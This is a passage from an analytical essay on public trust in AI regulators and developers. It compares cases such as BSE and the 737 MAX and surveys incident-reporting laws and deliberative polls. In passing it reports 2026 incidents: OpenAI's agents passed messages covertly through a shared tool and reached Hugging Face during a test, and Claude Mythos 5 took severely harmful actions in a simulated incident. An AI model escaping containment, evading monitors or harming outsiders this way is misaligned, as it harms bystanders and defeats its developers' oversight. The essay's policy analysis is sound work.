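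Even after a complete investigation, some details shouldn't go to everyone, because a full record of an attack can teach others to repeat it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured publishing the broad conclusions of risk assessments and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested some legal protection for companies that report risks early. Tiered disclosure would let a developer warn the public without explaining how to repeat an attack. It would also give the developer a respectable excuse for withholding embarrassing findings, unless someone outside the company had read the whole record and could say what was missing.

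## What a revelation does to the credibility of regulators

Outsiders who read a developer's private records need the public's trust too. These outsiders are increasingly government bodies, and a company's failure can damage their reputations along with its own. People may blame a regulator for missing the danger, for being too close to the company, or for having told them earlier that there was nothing to worry about. The first problem calls for better inspectors, the second for more distance from the company, and the third for admitting how much the regulator doesn't know.

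### Reassurance about BSE

BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that British vets identified in cattle in 1986. Ministers thought the risk to people was remote and repeatedly said beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger to show his confidence. New research was already changing scientists' view of the risk, but the government didn't tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*.

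On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, as a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Its first victim, Stephen Churchill, had died the previous May at 19. About 180 people in Britain have died of it.

In October 2000, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips cleared the government of lying but criticised officials for concealing BSE in the first six months, The Independent reported. The government had believed its own reassurances and had feared that the public would overreact. Phillips nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. He found that people felt betrayed in March 1996 and that confidence in official statements about risk was "a further casualty of BSE" (Hansard, 2000). He also blamed people whom the public might have expected to be independent. Two successive chief medical officers had wrongly given the impression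 that eating beef carried no risk, and the government's scientific advisers had ended up almost setting policy, according to a review of the inquiry, *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003).

People can reasonably feel betrayed by officials who told no lies. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that officials would reassure the public whatever the evidence. Suppose also that 20% of the things such officials call safe turn out to be harmful, compared with 0.1% of the things candid officials call completely safe. If officials call something completely safe and it then causes harm, the likelihood ratio is 200, and the person's suspicion rises from 10% to 96%. If the officials had instead said there was a 5% chance of harm, the ratio would have been only 4 and the suspicion would have risen to 31%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much credibility a small qualification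 can save a regulator that turns out to be wrong. However, a qualified statement reassures people less when it is made.

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had been responsible both for supporting farmers and for keeping food safe. The government gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000. The agency was independent of the ministry and could publish its advice to ministers. Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000) shows that by October the agency was reviewing the BSE controls at public meetings.

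James and Marks recorded a recovery in British confidence over biotechnology by 2002. The agency may also have contributed to this, though the figures cover companies and universities too.

### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 one crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Software that pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor contributed to both crashes.

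Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published their investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX on 16 September 2020. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's influence over how the FAA supervised it and "conflicted representation" among the investigation's five main factors. The second refers to Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to check the company's work on the agency's behalf. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), quotes the finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

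After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public didn't learn of the estimate until a hearing in December 2019. After the second crash, China grounded the plane on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March.

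Neither Phillips nor the committee measured public trust before and after the revelations, so their reports show only what investigators thought of the regulators. The reactions of other aviation authorities are a better test of the FAA's credibility, because those authorities understand its work and had usually relied on its approvals. Europe's regulator insisted on its own review of the redesigned plane and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

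In both cases the regulator had several faults, so it is hard to say which most damaged its credibility. The BSE inquiry blamed the ministry's reassurances more than its closeness to farmers, though the ministry's double role gave it a reason to reassure. The regulator's closeness to Boeing helps explain why it missed the problems with the 737 MAX.

### Repeated false alarms

A regulator that wants to avoid such misses can warn earlier, but more of its warnings will then be false. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents $20 million of damage if the danger is real. The precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, so a regulator could be right to issue a warning with an almost 95% chance of being false. But people may stop listening after repeated false warnings, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect.

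Tornado warnings are the best-studied example. American forecasters warn of about seven in ten tornadoes, and about three-quarters of their warnings are false alarms. For every 100 tornadoes, that means about 70 correct warnings, 30 misses and 210 false alarms.

Studies disagree about the harm false alarms do. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter) compared parts of the United States from 1986 onwards and found more deaths and injuries where more warnings had been false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) put that increase at 29% to 40%. Its own survey found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but a county's actual rate of false alarms didn't predict how frequent residents thought they were.

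If people don't notice the false alarms, lost trust can't easily explain why they stay put, so something else about those counties may be responsible. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people acted on warnings. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. However, people were reporting their own behaviour, and the most cautious may pay more attention to every warning.

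The salt-spreading experiment described earlier provides cleaner evidence because the researchers controlled the warnings. It did find a moderate cry-wolf effect, but Lim and colleagues note that reducing false alarms below the usual level didn't significantly improve compliance. If a forecaster already has a poor record, more false alarms may therefore reduce compliance further, but a slight improvement may not raise it much.

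Staying silent doesn't protect trust either. According to Lim and colleagues, a 2015 study by Ripberger and others found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes a trade-off in which forecasters have issued fewer false alarms since 2012 but have also detected fewer tornadoes and given less notice.

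Trust may collapse sooner when the warning comes from a single loud source and responding is a burden. Nautilus interviewed residents of Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington state, where the evacuation siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake. One said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Faulty equipment caused these alarms, which is harder to forgive than a sensible forecast that proves wrong. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can limit scepticism, so after a false alarm a regulator should explain what it had seen and why it acted.

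The cry-wolf effect is probably a distant problem for AI regulators. They have issued few warnings, and the power plant experiment suggests that a first false alarm may even raise trust. An agency that has never delayed a model should worry more about missing a real danger.

### Who receives news of AI incidents

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws that share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

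| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
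| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois penalties and notes that the audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

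Reporting deadlines would have made little difference in July 2026, because OpenAI admitted its agents' role the day after learning of it. Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until September, so no deadline would have started before then. Reporting duties do nothing about incidents that a developer hasn't noticed, which is the best argument for audits.

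It's also unclear which incidents count. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes one category as loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was injured at Hugging Face. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes another category that covers models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards. That fits better, but a company's lawyers could dispute it.

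The public will see little of what California receives. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the bill text in Sidley's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without company names. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says these are due every three months. Illinois will be more open about audits, because developers must publish redacted versions, according to the law's sponsor in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Both states also let members of the public report incidents, so a victim such as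 Hugging Face could go to the state directly.

The European Union has stronger penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

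The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It can discover misbehaviour, as it did with Mythos 5, but it can't order the developer to do anything. The US federal government has also chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves, with outside assessments and tighter internal controls, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

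### Confidential reports

Aviation offers a good argument for keeping some reports private. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same after misreading the same instructions. United had warned its pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year, the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes identifying details from the reports, then publishes warnings and a searchable database. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

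AI developers could use a similar reporting system for near misses, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox but harms nobody. If OpenAI had reported in late May that its agents were passing messages through a shared software tool, other developers could have checked their own tests. But removing names works best when thousands of pilots might have filed a report, and there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved. Pilots also report as individuals, while an AI company would have to let its staff do the same or decide for itself what to send. Illinois has taken a step towards individual reporting by requiring confidential channels for employees who raise concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

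Confidentiality also creates a risk for the agency that receives the reports. If California's emergency office had a warning on file and a disaster followed, the public would learn that officials had known and kept quiet. In the power plant experiment, a concealed miss damaged trust more than anything else.

Aviation avoids much of this by treating accidents differently from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates crashes and publishes its findings, including the FAA's mistakes. The equivalent for AI would be to keep reports of near misses confidential but publish the lessons, and to publish investigations of real incidents.

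### Trust in governments to regulate AI

The public's baseline trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely across countries. In March and April 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Some of the results, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), appear below.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI |
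|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| India | 65% |
| Average of 30 countries | 54% |
| Germany | 49% |
| France | 42% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

These figures predate the incidents of 2026, and they depend on the question asked. When Pew asked Americans that spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", 44% said they did. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

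Americans' trust in regulators also follows party politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026, a period in which the presidency changed hands, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well in late September, when the break-ins and the extinction warnings were in the news. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found similar discontent among voters in October.

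People who distrust the present government don't necessarily oppose regulation. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. Asked to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate it, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted none of those listed. But "independent experts" is an attractive label, and the question didn't say who would choose or pay them.

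### Designs that could earn trust

These cases give the most support to making regulators independent of the industry, of any ministry that promotes it, and of the party in power. The Food Standards Agency achieved independence from such a ministry. Fixed terms for an American agency's leaders might soften the partisan swings, though the agency would still depend on Congress for money. Complete independence from the industry is unrealistic because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for developers. The FAA relied on Boeing's staff for the same reason. Illinois repeats part of that arrangement by having the developer hire its own auditor. A state agency could instead choose the auditor and bill the developer.

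The power to stop a system has more mixed effects on a regulator's credibility. Of the good news Slovic described about an imaginary plant, the most effective item was that a citizens' board could close it, and a body that can only advise offers people much less protection. But people will also hold a regulator with that power responsible for every model it allows. The FAA's decision to wait hurt its credibility so much because it could have grounded the 737 MAX in 2018. None of the three state laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. If a model later causes harm, regulators in those states can fairly say they never approved it, but the public may not accept that excuse.

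Regulators should be easier to trust if they publish their decisions, especially decisions to let a model stay in use. A regulator could give its estimate of the risk, the evidence behind it and what would change its mind. If harm followed, outsiders could then judge whether it had taken a reasonable risk or had favoured the company. A standing rule to publish should also earn more trust than a single act of openness. Some details would have to stay secret, but attackers can rarely learn much from a risk estimate. If the FAA had published its estimate of 15 crashes when its analysts produced it in December 2018, airlines and foreign regulators could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX themselves, three months before the second crash.

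## Whether the public can hold a calibrated attitude

Risk estimates and incident reports do the public little good unless people's trust responds to them. Ideally, trust would be calibrated, so that it matches trustworthiness and changes when trustworthiness does. There is a serious argument that nobody can do this with frontier AI. It gives good reason to doubt that people can know exactly how much trust a developer deserves, but less reason to doubt that they can tell a better developer from a worse one.

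### Three tests of calibration

The idea comes from research on automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use such cases to argue that people's trust should be appropriate to what a machine can do. Appropriate trust has three parts:

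- *Level.* Trust is neither higher nor lower than the system's capability justifies.
- *Sensitivity*, which Lee and See call resolution. A large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust.
- *Distinction*, which they call specificity. Trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time, and doesn't spread over the whole system for good.

Lee and See wrote about trust in machines, which depends mostly on capability. Trust in a developer also depends on its honesty and care, but the same three tests apply.

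An invented example shows how someone can pass one test and fail another. Suppose we could score a developer's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 on two tasks: answering everyday questions accurately, and containing its agents during tests. The developer improves its containment between June and September. One person gives the developer a 5 on both tasks throughout, and another is wary of the developer.

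| | Answers, June | Answers, September | Containment, June | Containment, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual trustworthiness | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Steady person's trust | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wary person's trust | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The steady person has the right level of trust on average, since the true scores also average 5, but fails the other two tests. The wary person is always two points too low but notices the improvement and knows which task the developer does badly. Each person's ratings miss the true scores by two points on average. A pollster who asked only about general trust would call the steady person's answer perfect and the wary person's too harsh.

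The wary person's attitude is still more useful than the steady person's. The wary person rewards the developer for improving, and adding two points to each of the wary person's four scores would make them all accurate, while no correction that simple would fix the steady person's scores.

### High trust, scepticism and agreement with experts

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should want people to trust the trustworthy and mistrust the untrustworthy. Companies and governments often talk of rebuilding trust as if more were always better, which she calls a stupid aim in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. In another lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, her opposite example is parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

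O'Neill points out that a sensible reply to "Do you trust schoolteachers?" is "To do what?" She would trust one teacher she knows to teach children to read, but not to drive the school minibus. To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

General scepticism fails for the same reason as general trust. O'Neill separates attitudes, which apply to every member of a group alike, from judgements, which vary by case. "I don't trust AI companies" is an attitude, and someone can hold it whatever the evidence about particular companies. A sceptic who asks for evidence and changes their mind when it arrives is making judgements, and may be well calibrated.

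Calibration also differs from agreement with experts. According to Stanford HAI, 84% of American AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For how people do their jobs, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expect a positive effect. These gaps don't show that the public trusts developers too little. The experts had written or presented work for AI conferences, and the questions were about the technology's benefits, which even a dishonest company could deliver.

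A more troubling gap concerns how fast AI will progress. When a forecasting panel asked the public and experts about future AI capabilities, their views matched in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public usually expected slower progress. Someone who underestimates what a model can do will also underestimate the damage it could cause by escaping a test.

Trust can be at the right level by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), call trust "warranted" only if trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts an AI system because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the user would trust it just as much. This suggests testing whether trust is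 warranted by measuring it, changing how trustworthy the system is, and measuring trust again. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

Distrust can be unwarranted too. Someone who distrusts a developer because its data centre is noisy may be right that its agents are badly contained, but better containment won't change their mind.

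### The case that calibration is impossible

The argument against calibration starts from the claim that nobody knows how trustworthy frontier models are, so trust has nothing to match. Experts do disagree about the worst risks. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated the risk at above 10% within a decade.

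These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so part of the spread doesn't reflect real disagreement. The gap in the tournament is harder to dismiss, because both groups answered the same question and their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight after months of exchanging arguments.

But these are forecasts about AI systems that mostly don't exist yet. People deciding whether to trust a developer today can ask narrower questions that experts agree on more, such as whether its monitors were running during a test or whether it told the victim promptly. Comparing developers is also easier than scoring them. Nobody can prove that a developer deserves a 4 and not a 6, but a developer that opens its records to outside investigators gives people better grounds for trust than one that refuses. Ignorance therefore makes the test of level very hard to pass, but people can still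 pass the tests of sensitivity and distinction.

Calibration is also difficult because the news favours bad events. As O'Neill points out, a few bad cases can't show whether a whole profession is untrustworthy or getting worse. To judge that, readers would need to know how many chances there were for something to go wrong.

Publishing that number is of limited help because there are several to choose from. A reader could conclude from one company's figures that harm almost never happens or that it usually does. Anthropic first reported three real incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. Dividing all four known incidents by the 481 million transcripts in its wider search gives a rate of one in 120 million. In the simulated copy of its incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

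The figures conflict because they answer different questions. A clearer report would separate them:

rate of harm = chance that the model can reach an outsider × chance that it does harm if it can

Most test runs probably gave the model no way to reach anybody, which made the first number small. The 80% is a rough estimate of the second number, for one scenario. A developer can lower the first number by fixing its test environment and the second by training the model differently, so a reader who had both would also know which problem remained.

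Prior beliefs are a further obstacle, but as the Bayesian example showed, people can reason well from different starting points and still disagree. Sensitivity requires that they all adjust their views in response to evidence, and a trusting disposition doesn't seem to prevent that. Lee and See describe research in which people inclined to trust others were better at predicting who was trustworthy. In one study of automation, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the machine's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Political loyalty may do more than a trusting temperament to keep people from changing their views, so these findings only partly address the problem.

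Finally, many people hear little about AI, and they can't respond to incidents they never hear of. In a survey of Americans by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), 30% had read or heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 39% some, and 31% a little or nothing. Among political independents, 46% had heard a little or nothing.

The public as a whole can still respond. If the 30% who follow AI closely lowered their trust by two points on a ten-point scale and nobody else changed, average trust would fall by 0.6 points. That change is in the right direction, but too small if everyone should have moved by two points. The people who follow AI closely also include journalists, legislators and the staff who choose software for large companies, so their judgement may affect a developer more than the average would suggest.

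### What helps people calibrate

Research on automation suggests that people trust an aid more appropriately when they know what it can do. But Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, described research on the psychology of trust calibration as rather scarce. Much of this research concerns people who use a machine and watch how it performs. The public never watches a developer contain its agents, so it would have to rely on published figures alone.

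Presentation can raise confidence without improving judgement. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool but didn't significantly increase their accuracy.

Warnings may do little to correct this. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine or AI, some with a disclaimer, for instance that the information might be inaccurate or incomplete. According to the paper's subtitle, AI disclaimers create overconfidence, but the evidence for this is a handful of written comments. One participant felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

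The ratings don't establish any such effect. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, and the highest rating for a real one was 3.40, so it's doubtful that the ratings measured a disclaimer's influence at all. Still, a standard warning under every answer doesn't tell people which answers to doubt.

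Deliberative polls give people much more help. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held with Stanford University in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave.

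| Country | AI has a positive impact, before | After | Rise in agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 2.9 points |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 3.9 points |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | Over 11 points |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | Over 11 points |

Participants became more favourable to AI and more aware of one of its faults at the same time. This meets the test of distinction, since people who had simply grown more enthusiastic would probably have played the fault down. The views of people who had and hadn't used chatbots also generally moved closer together, so prior experience didn't stop them from changing their minds.

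The results have clear limits. Only about 9% of the people first interviewed took part, and those willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually open to persuasion. The share who had used a chatbot rose by between 7 and 12 points over the same period, so some people may have changed their minds because they tried one. Most importantly, opinions that became more favourable didn't necessarily become more accurate, since nobody knows what the right percentage was.

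Other exercises had similar results. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll with a control group, in which people became more supportive of AI in public decisions after learning about three specific uses (resettling refugees, moving people from welfare into work, and parole). In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but were open to those if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Participants adjusted their trust to the task and the safeguard, much as O'Neill does with the schoolteacher and the minibus.

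Local assemblies can go into more detail. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how their county government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Their agreement shows that they could work through a difficult subject together, but not that their trust was well placed.

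All of these participants had information and time that most people lack, so the exercises are better evidence of what the public could do than of what it does now. None of them varied how trustworthy the AI was, as Jacovi and colleagues recommend. A future deliberative poll could give half its groups the record of a developer that monitors its tests and half the record of one that doesn't. If both halves were equally reassured, deliberation would be producing confidence regardless of the developer's record. The British innovation charity Nesta is optimistic that people can calibrate, reporting that they adjust their level of concern when they learn what an organisation has done about a risk. It warns managers that people will probably see through empty assurances.

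### Relying on intermediaries

If most people can't judge frontier models themselves, they could rely on someone who can. We do this when we trust doctors or engineers because of their role, and Jacovi and colleagues count expert opinion as a source of warranted trust.

People may already base their trust in AI more on how it is governed than on what they know about it. Lucau and colleagues describe a statistical model, based on a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which confidence in how AI is governed predicted trust in AI far more strongly than knowledge of AI did (coefficients of 0.62 and 0.11). The comparison slightly overstates the role of governance, because the measure included confidence in the organisations that develop AI, which is close to trust in AI itself. General trust in the state doesn't seem to be enough, so an AI evaluator would have to earn trust of its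 own. Danes trust their national institutions much more than Romanians do, but trust AI slightly less (3.8 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale).

People who rely on an intermediary still have to judge it. According to a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, and people need trust precisely because "all guarantees are incomplete". But an evaluator is easier to judge than a model. An ordinary reader can understand who pays METR, whether a developer can delete its findings, and whether it has ever published a conclusion that a developer disliked. The answers are public, though mixed, as the terms of its OpenAI investigation showed.

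The intermediary also has to produce something people can use. O'Neill argues that many systems of accountability fail to do this, either because their reports are too complex or because a simple summary hides dubious assumptions. School league tables, for example, may treat top grades in all subjects as equivalent. A single safety score for each AI developer would hide similar assumptions, but few people will read METR's 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack. A short set of separate ratings for containment, monitoring and candour would preserve some of the distinctions people need to calibrate their trust.

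O'Neill makes the simpler suggestion that organizations make themselves vulnerable to the people whose trust they want. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. A developer could make itself vulnerable by agreeing in advance to publish whatever an outside evaluator finds, or by accepting liability for any damage its agents do to strangers. People who know nothing about AI can understand a promise that would cost the developer money if the developer was careless.

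### Distrust as the default

The other fallback is to distrust developers until they show that their models are safe. This seems fair, because developers hold most of the evidence and trusting a dangerous model could do far more harm than avoiding a safe one.

This position is stronger if it means withholding trust without assuming the worst. Jacovi and colleagues point out that distrust is more than the absence of trust, because it includes a belief that the other party may not act in your interest. Someone with no evidence about a developer has no basis for that belief either.

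People can be cautious about using an AI system without distrusting its developer. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. Suppose an AI agent would save you $50 worth of time by managing your bank account, but would cost you $10,000 if it went wrong. It would be worth using only if you thought the chance of failure was below about 0.5%. Someone who is 99% sure that the agent would work should therefore still refuse to use it, and could do so while thinking quite well of its developer.

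People who distrust developers by default also need to say what evidence would change their minds. Distrust that no evidence could change fails the test of sensitivity and gives developers no reason to improve. The condition "until safety is shown" is not specific enough, because a clean record may show very little. A more specific condition would be that an outside evaluator tries and fails to get past a developer's monitors.

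Individuals can apply the default only to products they choose to use. You can refuse to let an AI agent into your bank account, but Hugging Face had no chance to refuse OpenAI's test. Distrust protects bystanders only if someone with authority acts on it, for example by requiring developers to show that their containment works before testing a model's ability to attack.
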